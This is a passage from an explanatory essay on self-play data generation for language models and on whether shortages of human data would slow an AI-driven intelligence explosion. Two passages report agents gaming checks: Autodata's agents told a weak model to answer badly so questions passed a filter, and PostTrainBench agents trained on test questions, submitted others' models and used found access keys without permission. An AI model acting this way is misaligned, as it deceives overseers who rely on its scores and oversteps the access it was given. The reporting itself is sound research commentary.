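One cause is that many of the problems have no answer, some because they leave out a condition or contradict themselves. Li, Huang and colleagues took 200 of R-Zero's problems from each of five rounds and asked GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model, whether each was valid. The share it judged valid fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth.

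R-Zero's filter made this worse. Huang and colleagues had expected it to remove bad problems, because the Solver's answers to a nonsensical question would rarely match. But only 27.6% of the problems that passed the filter in the fifth round were valid. This is probably because the filter removes valid problems that the Solver gets right nine times out of ten. Ambiguous questions may pass because they can split the Solver's attempts between two readings, which makes them look like problems of medium difficulty.

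Li, Huang and colleagues tested whether this mattered by training two copies of a model on 1,273 problems each. Both sets contained the same 766 valid problems. The other 507 were left invalid in one set and repaired by GPT-5.6 Sol in the other. The copy trained on the repaired problems scored 49.9 and the other scored 46.5, so the invalid problems did harm performance. They probably aren't the whole explanation, because the Challenger also kept generating the same kind of problem.

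One problem describes a farm with 20 chickens and rabbits that have 56 legs in total, and another describes a car park with 20 motorbikes and cars that have 56 wheels in total. The two share few words, but both reduce to $x + y = 20$ and $2x + 4y = 56$, so a Solver that has mastered one learns almost nothing from the other. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar pair to explain what it calls the diversity illusion. During R-Zero's training, the repetition penalty fell, which suggested growing variety, but actual repetition rose. The penalty compares only the wording of problems within the current batch, so the Challenger can reword the same problem or return to problems from earlier batches without being penalised.

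In the fifth round, three types of problem made up 59.5% of the sample that Li, Huang and colleagues examined. R-Zero's wording check had split the most common type into 22 groups, so the repetition penalty on each was tiny.

R-Diverse fixes both gaps. A coding model turns each problem into a short program without the story, so that rabbits and cars both become plain variables. R-Diverse then compares those programs instead of the wording. It also stores problems from earlier rounds and penalizes new ones that resemble them. The 4-billion-parameter model reached 50.7 after three rounds and 52.6 after five, compared with 49.1 for R-Zero. But when Li, Huang and colleagues ran R-Diverse, its best score was only 0.7 points above R-Zero's.

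Their own system, R-Quest, also handles broken problems. Before self-play starts, the Solver learns to identify invalid problems from examples labelled by GPT-5.6 Sol. The Challenger then loses reward for problems that the Solver calls invalid in most of its attempts. To catch repeats, a frozen copy of the original model compares each new problem with eight others and rejects it if any is of the same type. If a fraction $q$ of the batch is of that type, the new problem passes with probability of about $(1-q)^8$. This is 43% when $q$ is 10% and 6% when it is 30%, so common types quickly become rare but occasional repeats still get through.

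R-Quest was still improving in its tenth round, when it scored 5.8 points above the untrained model and 17.3 above R-Zero. Training on GPT-5.6 Sol's labels alone added less than a point, and most of the improvement came from the self-play that followed. The Solver was still given some of those labelled examples in every round, so the system never relied entirely on its own judgments. A frontier developer would have no stronger model to consult, so it would have to get such labels from its own best model or from people.

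### Narrow subjects and missing checks

Even valid and distinct problems can come from too small a part of mathematics, and a Solver that gets only number puzzles won't learn geometry. Mishra (2026) argues in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* that a problem-setter will settle on a few familiar types of problem that reliably earn rewards, unless something makes it try others.

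Mishra's system, Prism, divides mathematics into 128 regions and gives a bonus reward for problems in regions it has seldom covered. A problem from a region not yet covered gets about twice the reward of an equally difficult one from a region with average coverage. Prism also starts each new problem-setter from the latest Solver, so that the problem-setter doesn't fall behind. Among the self-play systems he compared, Prism had the best score on six of seven benchmarks, and it beat R-Zero by about four points on two of them. But the map of 128 regions comes from about 12,500 problems in an existing training set, and Mishra acknowledges that the method isn't strictly data-free.

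A different failure occurs when the problem-setter stops receiving rewards. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) describes a system in which one training rule made the Solver's attempts at each problem nearly identical. The Solver then solved each problem either every time or never, and the problem-setter received no reward in either case. A training rule that kept some variety in the attempts avoided this.

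*Survive or Collapse* (2026) tries to separate the effect of filtering from that of rewards. It uses tasks like Absolute Zero's, in which the Solver predicts what a program prints, and a similar task in a tiny made-up language that excludes other influences. Some runs used a filter that tested each problem by running it, while others had the filter off. The rewards for the problem-setter and the Solver came either from the true answer or from the model's own judgment. Across seven combinations of these settings for each task, turning off the filter caused a collapse that never reversed, whatever the rewards were.

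When the Solver still graded itself, giving the problem-setter access to the true answers made the collapse faster than having no outside check at all. Presumably the problem-setter got better at finding questions that the Solver answered wrongly, and the Solver then trained on its wrong answers.

R-Zero's own tests fit the conclusion that filtering matters. Without its filter, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 1.7 points lower in mathematics and 4.5 points lower on general reasoning. Although the filter let in many broken problems, it was still better than no filter, at least over the first few rounds.

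Molfetta and colleagues returned to board games to get a check that a model can't fool. They trained game-playing networks by self-play, recorded which moves the networks evaluated and what followed, and discarded any record they couldn't reproduce by replaying the game. They then turned the remaining records into written reasoning for a language model. Training on this text raised one 4-billion-parameter model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 24.1 to 36.6, although the text included no mathematics. The gains varied with the starting model. Because a separate network produced the data, the language model's own errors couldn't corrupt it.

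### A little human data, or a library

Most of these remedies change the problem-setter's rewards. R-Few, a system by Yu, Liang and colleagues, instead gives the Challenger up to five outside examples before it writes each problem. The examples come from a small sample of WebInstruct, a collection of about 232,000 questions mined from the web. The Solver trains on both the sampled questions and the invented ones. R-Few's average scores on nine benchmarks were as follows.

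| Training | Model with 4 billion parameters | Model with 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few with about 2,300 examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few with about 11,600 examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE, which uses a library of documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner, which uses all 232,000 examples | 54.3 | 56.0 |

With the larger model, self-play using 5% of the human examples did slightly better than a conventional method using all of them. With the smaller model, it closed only about 40% of the gap between R-Zero and General-Reasoner. This comparison hints that larger models get more from each example, in which case self-play would need less human data as models improve. Two model sizes are too few to establish that, and both models are far from the frontier.

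A test by Yu, Mou and colleagues helps explain why a few examples make such a difference. They asked several models to invent 1,000 tasks without any examples, and measured how many distinct kinds of task resulted. DeepSeek-V4 produced the equivalent of about 12 and GPT-5.5 about 11. With a set of 175 existing tasks as a starting point, the best prompting method produced about 29, more than the 20 in the set itself. So large models also invent a narrow range of tasks on their own, and a small amount of outside material can widen it considerably.

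SPICE, one of the systems in the table, gets its outside material from documents. The Challenger reads a passage and writes a question that can be checked against it. In our lawyer's field, it might read a judgment about a liability cap, describe the clause and ask whether a court would enforce it. The answer comes from the judge's ruling, which was not written for an AI developer.

All of this is stored human data, since WebInstruct and the document library existed before these experiments.

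### Environments that an AI system builds

The problems so far have been single questions, but much of what developers now pay experts for is whole training environments. In *SPADE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had one model build such environments and learn in them. The model first acts as the Environment Designer and writes a complete Python program with a starting situation, rules for what each action does, and a score. A very simple program might give a player six guesses at a five-letter word and show which letters are right after each guess. The same model then plays in the environment as the Reasoning Agent.

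The Designer also writes a hint, and its reward is

$$\text{the agent's score with the hint} - \text{its score without the hint}$$

If the agent scores 0.9 with the hint and 0.2 without, the Designer's reward is 0.7. The reward is 0 if the environment is impossible, because both scores are 0, or if it is trivial, because both are 1. This avoids some of R-Zero's trouble with telling hard problems from broken ones, because a hint helps only if the problem can be solved. But a hint that gave away the secret word would produce a large gap between the scores without making the game more useful.

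Liu, Yu and colleagues compared SPADE with training on fixed sets of environments, including 400 that people had built by hand. On a 30-billion-parameter model, SPADE beat the best of these by an average of 5.3 points across eight benchmarks of mathematics, science, code and reasoning. A version for using software tools raised scores by 5.7 points on one test and 13.9 on another. Unlike a fixed set, SPADE's environments became more complicated as the agent improved.

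This is the most direct evidence that AI-built environments can replace ones that people build, though only for games and tool use, where the program that runs the environment can also do the scoring. SPADE hasn't attempted the kind of work an expert does when inventing a mining company's emails and deciding what a good recommendation would look like. The Designer also depended on human writing. Seeing documents from a large pre-training collection proved critical, as did having a memory of its earlier environments. Liu, Yu and colleagues argue that without documents, a model can't set itself challenges beyond what it already knows.

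### Agents that do the data work

In R-Zero and SPADE, researchers designed the procedure and the models carried it out. An agent could also take over the data worker's whole job, which includes examining examples, finding what is wrong with them and changing how they are made. Meta's Autodata does this for questions based on computer science papers. Its agent directs one model that writes questions, a weak and a strong model that answer them, and a judge. It accepts a question only if the weak model averages at most 65%, the strong one scores between 60% and 95%, and the gap is at least 20 points. When a question fails, the agent sends the reasons to the question-writing model and requests a new question from a different angle. Each paper usually takes several rounds.

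Meta then had another AI system improve the agent. This system tried 233 changes to the agent's instructions and code and kept 126 of them, and the share of questions that separated the weak model from the strong one rose from 12.8% to 42.4%. The changes dealt with faults that a human supervisor would also look for, such as questions that gave away their own answers. A small model trained on Autodata's questions did better than one trained on questions written in a single attempt.

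The agents also cheated. Some told the weak model to give weak answers, which satisfies the rule about the gap without improving the question. Some questions were hard for a bad reason, such as depending on an exact figure from one paper's experiments. Meta's researchers found these problems by inspection and have only partly fixed the cheating.

*PostTrainBench* (2026) is a broader test. It gives an agent a small pre-trained model, a benchmark to improve on, one high-end processor and ten hours. The agent has to find or make the data, choose a training method, run it and try again. The test uses four models and seven benchmarks, which cover mathematics, code, science, tool use, chat and health. In March 2026, the models trained by the best agent averaged 23.2%, while the versions released by the models' own developers averaged 51.1%.

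That comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage, because full teams built the official versions with far more than ten hours on one processor. Agents could beat the official versions on a single narrow goal. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, for example, did so by training a model to 89% on a test of tool use. The 23.2% is also from early 2026. By November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) was testing much newer agents on the same benchmark, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that have since raised scores by organising the agent's work better. One of them gives the agent a skill for making synthetic data, and uses reports on the trained model's weaknesses to decide what to generate next.

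*PostTrainBench* also recorded cheating. Agents trained on the test questions, submitted models that others had already trained, and generated data without permission using access keys they had found. Anyone looking only at the scores would have counted all of these as successes.

This benchmark's most interesting feature for automated AI research may be that it is itself a task with an automatic score. *RSI-Dojo* builds large numbers of similar tasks and trains models on records of agents solving them. AI research is closer to mathematics than to contract review in how easily work can be scored automatically, as long as the score is hard to cheat.

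### What "zero data" leaves in

*Absolute Zero* lists the training data for its own models as "no data", next to a rival that used 457,000 mathematics problems and 27,000 programming problems. *R-Zero* also claims to start from "zero data". These descriptions are accurate for the last stage of training, where nobody supplied problems or answers. The next table shows what people contributed elsewhere. It includes R1-Zero and SPADE, which make no such claim, for comparison.

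| System | Pre-trained model | Checker | Test set | Domain that people chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3 Base | Known answers and test cases | Competitions in mathematics and code, science questions | Mathematics, code and logic |
| Absolute Zero | Two versions of Qwen2.5 | A Python interpreter | Benchmarks in code and mathematics | Code |
| R-Zero | Qwen3 and OctoThinker | Majority vote | Benchmarks in mathematics and general reasoning | Mathematics |
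| R-Quest | Qwen3 and OctoThinker | Majority vote, after a validity check learned from GPT-5.6 Sol | The same, plus code | Mathematics |
| SPADE | Models of up to 30 billion parameters | Programs that the model writes | Benchmarks in mathematics, science, code and tool use | Games and tool use |

The pre-trained model is by far the largest of these contributions, since it contains what it learned from trillions of tokens. How much self-play adds seems to depend on that model. R-Zero raised the score of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by 6.5 points, but raised the scores of the 3- and 8-billion-parameter OctoThinker models, which descend from Meta's Llama, by only 2.7 and 2.1. Huang and colleagues chose OctoThinker because reinforcement learning had worked poorly on Llama models without further training. AlphaZero had no pre-training. It could begin with random moves because its games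 always end with a winner or a draw, but a language model that began with random letters would never produce a problem worth solving.

People usually have to build a checker only once. The same Python interpreter can be used for the next model, and a majority vote needs only a few lines of code. Some systems rely on other models for checking or guidance. R-Quest gets labels from GPT-5.6 Sol, and R-Diverse uses a coding model to compare problems. *J-Zero*, the system whose judge also learns, started with a judge trained partly on human labels. All of these models learned from people, so they contribute human data indirectly.

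Choosing a domain takes little work but has large consequences, because models can check their own answers more reliably in some subjects than in others. Huang and colleagues picked mathematics because its answers are objective enough for a vote to be informative. Yu, Mou and colleagues surveyed studies of self-play and found that most were in subjects where answers can be checked automatically. Parts of contract review could be checked this way too. The model, rather than the lawyer, could plant contradictions between clauses and use its notes on where they were as a reliable answer key. It could not use the same method to decide whether a client should accept the liability cap, which would require an AI judge or a person.

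Test sets are a human contribution that is easy to overlook because they don't enter training. Without one, nobody would have known that R-Zero peaked in its third round, because the signals inside the training loop looked fine. The repetition penalty was falling, and the Challenger was finding problems that split the Solver's votes. Li, Huang and colleagues used average benchmark scores to pick the best round of every system, including their own. Chen and colleagues found that in nearly all the papers they surveyed, an automatic signal likewise drives the improvement and people check the outcome.

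If people stopped producing new data, most of these systems could continue, because the pre-trained models, interpreters, documents and old tests would still exist. The tests would stop being useful first. Once a model scores close to 100% on a benchmark, the benchmark can no longer measure improvement, though it can still detect a decline as long as its answer key stays correct. For mathematics and code, an AI system could probably write harder tests with answers that a program can verify. For work without such a check, someone would have to decide what a better answer looks like.

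## Whether AI research can go beyond the human knowledge it was trained on

Self-play works best in mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers and the training data already covers most of what people know. AI systems that led AI research could still check many of their results, but they would soon be using methods that no person had explained. The need for human data might then fade, because the systems could learn from experiments. Or it might return, because the systems would have learned today's methods from millions of human examples, and there would be no such examples of the methods they invented.

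Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought essay on data bottlenecks, thinks data shortages will slow a software intelligence explosion but won't stop it from accelerating. He would be surprised if they made it take more than twice as long. He is less confident about the period before the explosion, when AI systems still have to catch up with human researchers. These systems have plenty of code to learn from but few records of good research taste, meaning judgment about which experiments are worth running. Skills learned by reinforcement learning also still transfer rather poorly between tasks.

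### Quantity, quality and coverage

Davidson distinguishes three kinds of shortage. A developer is short of quantity if it needs more of something it already has, such as programming tasks at the same level of difficulty. It is short of quality if its examples show the right skill but not to a high enough standard. It is short of coverage if it has no examples of the skill.

He doesn't expect the quantity of data to matter much during an intelligence explosion. Forecasts of an explosion extrapolate gains in efficiency, meaning the same capability from less compute and less data. A thousand agents can also test a thousand training methods on the same dataset. Forethought points out that a developer with a fixed stock of chips couldn't keep multiplying its training data anyway, because training on more data takes more compute. The developer could get more training signal from each task by scoring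 every step of an attempt instead of only the result, but that would be a one-time gain.

That leaves quality and coverage, and Davidson thinks that shortages of both will slow progress.

### The ceiling set by the best human examples

Davidson defines the "human-quality ceiling" as the best data that a developer can easily get from people or from things people have built. An expert's step-by-step recording of how to design a machine learning experiment would be about at the ceiling, and a good undergraduate's would be below it. Developers have so far improved their data by moving towards the ceiling. They filter out bad web pages and pay lawyers and bankers for demonstrations.

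To go above the ceiling, a developer has to construct better data than anyone has produced. It can let a model think about a problem for much longer than usual, train the next model to reach the same answer quickly, and repeat. Davidson expects this to work because it is often easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it. Experts already build training environments with tasks they couldn't do themselves, and a model's successful attempts are above the ceiling. But constructing data takes thought and scarce compute, so he expects each improvement to take longer than it would if experts could supply the examples.

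He thinks this slows progress only once. A system that is already above the ceiling can't draw on human examples for any further improvement. This makes each improvement harder by about the same amount, so later ones can still be faster than earlier ones.

Davidson also mentions a reason to think the whole effect is small. In many subjects, training data has been getting closer to the ceiling for years, and if progress there hasn't slowed, the ceiling may not matter much. A footnote in Forethought's essay describes how the effect could even be reversed. If data gets gradually harder to improve as it approaches the ceiling, developers already face a small extra slowdown every year, and past trends include it. Above the ceiling these slowdowns would end, and progress would accelerate more than the trends suggest. Davidson leans towards a sudden change at the ceiling instead, because copying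 what experts know seems to him a different activity from constructing something better.

### New techniques that no human corpus explains

Today's models mastered the transformer by reading millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that used it in different ways, not just the paper that introduced it. If an AI system invents a replacement for the transformer, nobody will have written such material about it. The same goes for a new programming language, and a new way of organising research could make human-built training environments out of date. Davidson calls the resulting disadvantage a "paradigm tax". A system that matches human researchers on existing techniques might fall behind them on techniques it invents.

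Davidson argues that adding a write-up of a new technique to the next model's training data won't help much while models have poor sample efficiency, meaning they need a lot of data to learn a skill. A handful of papers can't replace millions of varied examples. The AI system would have to write a large collection of tutorials, experiments and code, with no human text on the subject to mix in. A company could avoid this work by sticking to familiar techniques, but it would then miss out on better ones.

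In AI research, at least, the library could contain real results, because an agent can train a hundred small models with its new technique and record what goes wrong. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews from March 2024 in which five AI researchers imagined 30 AI copies replacing each employee, each copy thinking 30 times as fast as a person. One researcher suggested something roughly similar to the library, with most of the copies writing training data for the next model in teams that produced better work than any single copy. The interviewees estimated an overall speed-up of between 2 and 20 times, and most saw compute for experiments as the main limit. A library that needed thousands of experiments would compete for that compute.

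Human researchers have to learn new techniques too. A footnote credits Carl Shulman with the point that AI systems should eventually be much better than people at learning them, because thousands of copies can practise a new technique at once. Davidson expects the tax to disappear when learning methods are good enough for AI systems to pick up new ideas without a large human corpus.

### How a handicap affects acceleration

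To test the claim that a handicap can slow progress without stopping its acceleration, suppose three steps of AI progress would take 12, 6 and 3 months with no shortage of data. The table multiplies these times by different handicaps.

| Handicap at each step | First step | Second step | Third step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 6 | 3 | 21 |
| 1.5 every time | 18 | 9 | 4.5 | 31.5 |
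| 1.5, then 2.25, then 3.375 | 18 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 41.6 |
| 1.5, then 3, then 6 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 54 |

Davidson says that if every step takes 50% longer, each one is still half as long as the last. In his own example of an explosion, steps of 4 months and 1 month become 6 months and 1.5 months. But if the slowdown factor doubles with each step, every step takes 18 months and acceleration ends.

In general, if each step would take a fraction $q$ of the time of the last, and the handicap grows by a factor $g$ at each step, progress accelerates only if

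$$g\,q < 1$$

When $q$ is 0.5, the handicap can grow by anything less than 100% a step without ending the acceleration. That wide margin depends on the value chosen for $q$. Chan and colleagues use estimates from past AI research to model progress after full automation, and in their model each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the last. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, which leads to their estimate of a tenfold speed-up in about 17 months. With $q$ at 0.76, a handicap that grows by about 31% per doubling is enough to end the acceleration.

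If the handicap grew by a smaller amount, 20% per doubling of software quality, progress would still take about four years to become ten times as fast. By then software quality would have doubled about 27 times, a more than 100-million-fold improvement, and physical limits might well have stopped the improvement first. If the handicap instead stayed constant at 1.5, the 17 months would only lengthen to about 25.

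Even a constant handicap could look like the end of the explosion when it first appeared. In the same model, a doubling that took 4.5 months would normally be followed by one that took 3.4 months. If the 1.5 handicap began with the second doubling, that doubling would take 5.1 months and the third would take 3.9. An observer during the second doubling would see progress slow down and might conclude that AI research had run out of human knowledge to build on.

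The 76% is very uncertain too. It depends on the returns to research effort, $r$, which must be greater than 1 for progress to accelerate. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI, but two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1, one of them to 0.38. If the true value is below 1, AI progress would slow even with unlimited data.

### What could make the handicap grow

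Davidson argues that the handicap is constant because no human examples exist for any step above the ceiling. This premise is true, but the steps may differ in other ways. The system's first new technique would depart from methods that people have explained at length. The tenth might build on nine earlier inventions, each known only from machine-written libraries, so mistakes in one library could carry over into the next. R-Zero had a similar problem on a small scale when its answer key became less reliable as its problems got harder.

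Checking AI systems' work might also get harder as they move further beyond what people understand. A test of whether a training method reduces error works just as well on an AI system's tenth invention as on its first. But an AI judge of research plans might become less reliable, because its standards come from people who never used any of these inventions.

Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* says that each additional task is becoming more expensive for developers to solve, and that gains in one area don't spread neatly to others. This seems to support a growing handicap, but the forecasts may already account for some of it, since past estimates of $r$ allow for research getting harder. The loss of human data would change the forecasts only if it made research harder than those estimates already assume. However, better learning methods would reduce the handicap, and AI companies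 would have a strong incentive to find them.

A reader of Forethought's newsletter raised another possibility, that the explosion may not properly begin until AI systems learn about as efficiently as people. At a fast-moving frontier, researchers have to update their taste from a few recent results, and a system that needs thousands of examples would always be behind. A footnote in the essay gives a partial answer. When AI systems first match human researchers overall, people will still do the parts of the work for which there is little data, and this would be enough for an explosion with people still involved. Fully automated research would have to get by with constant testing and a great deal of thinking, and that clumsy substitute would have to be good enough on its own.

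### Skills that people have never written down

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, thinks the necessary data doesn't exist even for AI research. He told Transformer that such research requires many practical skills, including designing experiments, coordinating dozens of lines of research and running enormous computing clusters. People carry much of this knowledge in their heads, and some of it depends on studies that nobody has run.

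Recording it would be slow. Reed imagines every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wearing a camera, narrating their work and answering an AI system's questions. He thinks developers would need months of this to begin, the first attempt would fail, and learning to use the new kind of data would take more time. Delays like these could add several years to the process. He also doubts that automated researchers would be good at inventing new paradigms, an ability Davidson relies on to improve sample efficiency.

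The TSMC example is about making chips, which a software explosion doesn't require. Reed's point about coordinating research is more relevant, but AI companies are unusually well placed to collect data on how research is coordinated. The work happens on their own computers, and when agents do it, a record of each step already exists. That record may not show why an experienced researcher dropped an idea after looking at one graph.

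*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) is mainly about skills outside AI research. Reed argues that most text about a task describes it without recording how anyone did it, so training on it is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Better sample efficiency doesn't help if there is no relevant data, and simulations don't help when success depends on voters or customers whose preferences nobody knows yet. But Reed treats coding as an exception, because the text of a program is the work itself. His essay therefore supports the claim that an automated AI laboratory wouldn't quickly learn to run a company more than the claim that it couldn't improve its own software.

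Peter McIntyre, the head of Trajectory Labs, told Transformer that recordings of experts at work are probably too unstructured for current training methods, and that companies that try to build environments too quickly will "just produce slop". He said this could change. His evidence is about the period when AI systems still depend on experts to find their mistakes, and it supports Davidson's own worry that data could delay the automation of AI research.

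### What the spending on experts says about learning

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that the money developers spend on experts shows that models don't learn as people do. He says that teaching a model each skill takes hundreds of experts, who write examples and rubrics and explain their reasoning, whereas an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language. Reinforcement learning doesn't remove the need for experts, because a model has to succeed at least occasionally before it can learn from its successes.

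Patel had made a similar argument in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), where he quoted Beren Millidge's comparison of current AI training with the expert systems of earlier decades. Companies used to pay experts to put their thinking into code, and now they pay them for examples that a model can imitate.

Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, roughly 100,000 to a million times as many. Patel disputes the common reply that evolution gave people a head start, because the human genome is about 3 gigabytes, far too small to store anything like the parameters of a frontier model.

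Another reply is that larger models learn more from each token. Patel uses a well-known formula for a model's loss to show that this can't close the gap:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $E$ is the loss that would remain however large both became. The other letters are constants. Suppose a developer has divided its compute between size and data in the best way. If it could then make the model infinitely large, the second term would vanish, and it could use less data and still reach the same loss. The saving is

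$$\left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

which is about 8.5 with the usual values of 0.34 for $\alpha$ and 0.28 for $\beta$. Patel rounds it to 10. An infinitely large model would therefore still need at least 10,000 times as much data as a person.

Davidson accepts the size of the gap but disagrees about what it implies. Patel himself says that inefficient learning can be worthwhile, because a developer trains a model once and then uses it in billions of sessions. He also leaves open whether automated researchers that learn inefficiently could discover how to learn efficiently. His argument is therefore good evidence about how models learn now, but much weaker evidence about whether automated research would get stuck.

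### Learning methods that transfer

Davidson expects AI systems to learn about as efficiently as people, or more so, by the end of an explosion. The human brain proves that such learning is possible. Researchers could look for better training algorithms, make better synthetic data or try an entirely new approach. They could also improve in-context learning, in which a model learns from material in its input without changing its parameters. He admits it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of language model training has improved so far.

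Models can still get at least somewhat more out of existing data. Fang et al. (2026), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier*, let models look things up in their own training data while answering questions. On a broad test of knowledge, this helped about as much as a fivefold increase in pre-training compute. That is far less than 100,000-fold, and looking up a fact is easier than learning a skill.

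The next dispute is whether a learning method developed inside a data centre would work outside it. Davidson distinguishes the trained model from the method that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the method that trained AlphaZero works for both games. The transformer was designed for text and is now used for images, sound and robot control. An AI company could develop a method on some digital tasks, test it on very different ones, such as accounting software or an online game, and keep it only if it worked on both.

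Reed doubts that a closed laboratory could tell a good learning method from a bad one without real problems to try it on. He cites a finding that software maintainers would reject almost half of the submissions that passed an automatic coding benchmark. A system that improved only on such benchmarks might seem to be getting better when it isn't.

This objection is weaker for AI research itself, because the developer has direct access to the real work. It is more serious for medicine or law, and Davidson's plan for those fields involves a lot of new human data. He suggests that 1,000 people in each job could record their screens and wear cameras, which would give AI systems about 300 years of experience in four months. Human data would then be a large input again, but only after AI systems had taken over AI research.

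### How much past progress came from better data

Forecasts of an explosion assume that software will keep improving at roughly its past rate. That assumption becomes doubtful above the ceiling of human knowledge if much of the past improvement came from better human data each year. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Millidge credits data with much of the improvement. He allows for a few important new methods, but notes that even those depend heavily on datasets.

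Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an estimate that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed innovations from small models and measured how much more compute the models needed. These innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain. The switch to the transformer and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it trains on made up 88% of the gain they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. Both changes help more as training runs get larger.

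The study didn't measure the contribution of data, though its findings seem to leave little room for one. Gundlach and colleagues found estimates of up to a threefold gain from better data selection, but considered them highly uncertain and left them out. Fogelson later wrote in a forum comment that they don't claim data fills the remaining gap, and that their results concern loss, not performance on tasks. Better data might help a model answer questions without making it much better at predicting ordinary text.

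Patel and Jerry Han measured the effect of better data directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of about 15, less than the 44 that multiplying the two would give. Data therefore accounted for between about half and nine-tenths of the total reduction on a logarithmic scale, depending on which improvement one counts first.

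Patel and Han discuss the experiment's limits. Small models benefit more from carefully chosen text than large ones do, and some recipe improvements help only in large training runs. Most of the collections were also different selections from the same web archive, so the gains from better selection will eventually run out. But AI systems could take over selection. Patel and Han mention Ryan Greenblatt's point that automated researchers could find many such improvements by training models on different selections and comparing the results. The experiment did not cover expert demonstrations, synthetic data or reinforcement learning, so it gives no figure for the kind of data that the human-quality ceiling most affects.

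Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is that software improvements cut the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. At that rate, GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart, would differ in efficiency by a factor of a million. He doubts that changes in design alone could explain this, and thinks better data and larger training runs both contributed.

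If the gains came from larger training runs, a software explosion would be hard to sustain, because by definition its hardware hardly grows. Davidson says that if fixed training compute halved the pace of algorithmic progress, it would also halve $r$. With the average figures in Chan and colleagues' model, $r$ would fall from about 1.4 to 0.7, and progress would stop accelerating. If the gains came from better data, Ho thinks better training environments could drive an explosion, provided that AI systems can build them. After reviewing the evidence, he thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before, but he doesn't rule it out.

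### Discoveries with a check, and judgment without one

The clearest cases of AI systems going beyond the human record are in mathematics. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about points exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). By July, someone using Anthropic's Fable model had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify and very unlikely to be found by brute force.

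No human example could have contained these answers, so they are strong evidence that AI can surpass the best human work where results can be checked reliably. They are weaker evidence about the paradigm tax, because the models worked in branches of mathematics with large libraries of human work. An AI system that invented a new branch and then trained its successor to work in it would be a better test.

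Some AI research work can be checked quickly. *TasteVal* (2026) gives models a fixed research problem and measures how well they design experiments and draw conclusions, while a separate coding agent writes the programs. Twenty-four experts worked on its eight tasks under the same budgets as the models. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, beat the experts, and its runs cost about a thirtieth as much. The models' efficiency with experimental compute has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. This could be very useful during an intelligence explosion because, as *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* points out, better taste gets more out of limited compute.

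But the tasks are easy to verify and run on a single chip, and someone else has already chosen the problem. *TasteVal* also reports that the gains came from shallow or moderate optimisation, not novel ideas. The result is good evidence that AI systems can improve existing methods without new human examples, but it provides little evidence on whether they could choose a new direction for the field.

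*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer to that question by testing whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Baig, Joren and Benton estimate that a human researcher would agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. With only 92 pairs, chance could move the model's score by about ten points in either direction, so it is hard to say how much better than guessing it was.

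The answers also took a lot of work to produce. The researchers had to discuss their disagreements and revise their scores, and the benchmark includes only preferences they held strongly. In the forum discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators suggested that models would probably be much stronger already if practice on one hard-to-verify benchmark carried over well to others. If practice doesn't carry over, developers may need fresh human preferences for each kind of judgment.

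Human preferences would also be a poor guide for a system with better research taste than the researchers, because it would be marked wrong whenever it correctly chose a proposal they had rejected. A developer could carry out both proposals and compare the results, but that might take months, and someone would still have to decide which result was more useful.
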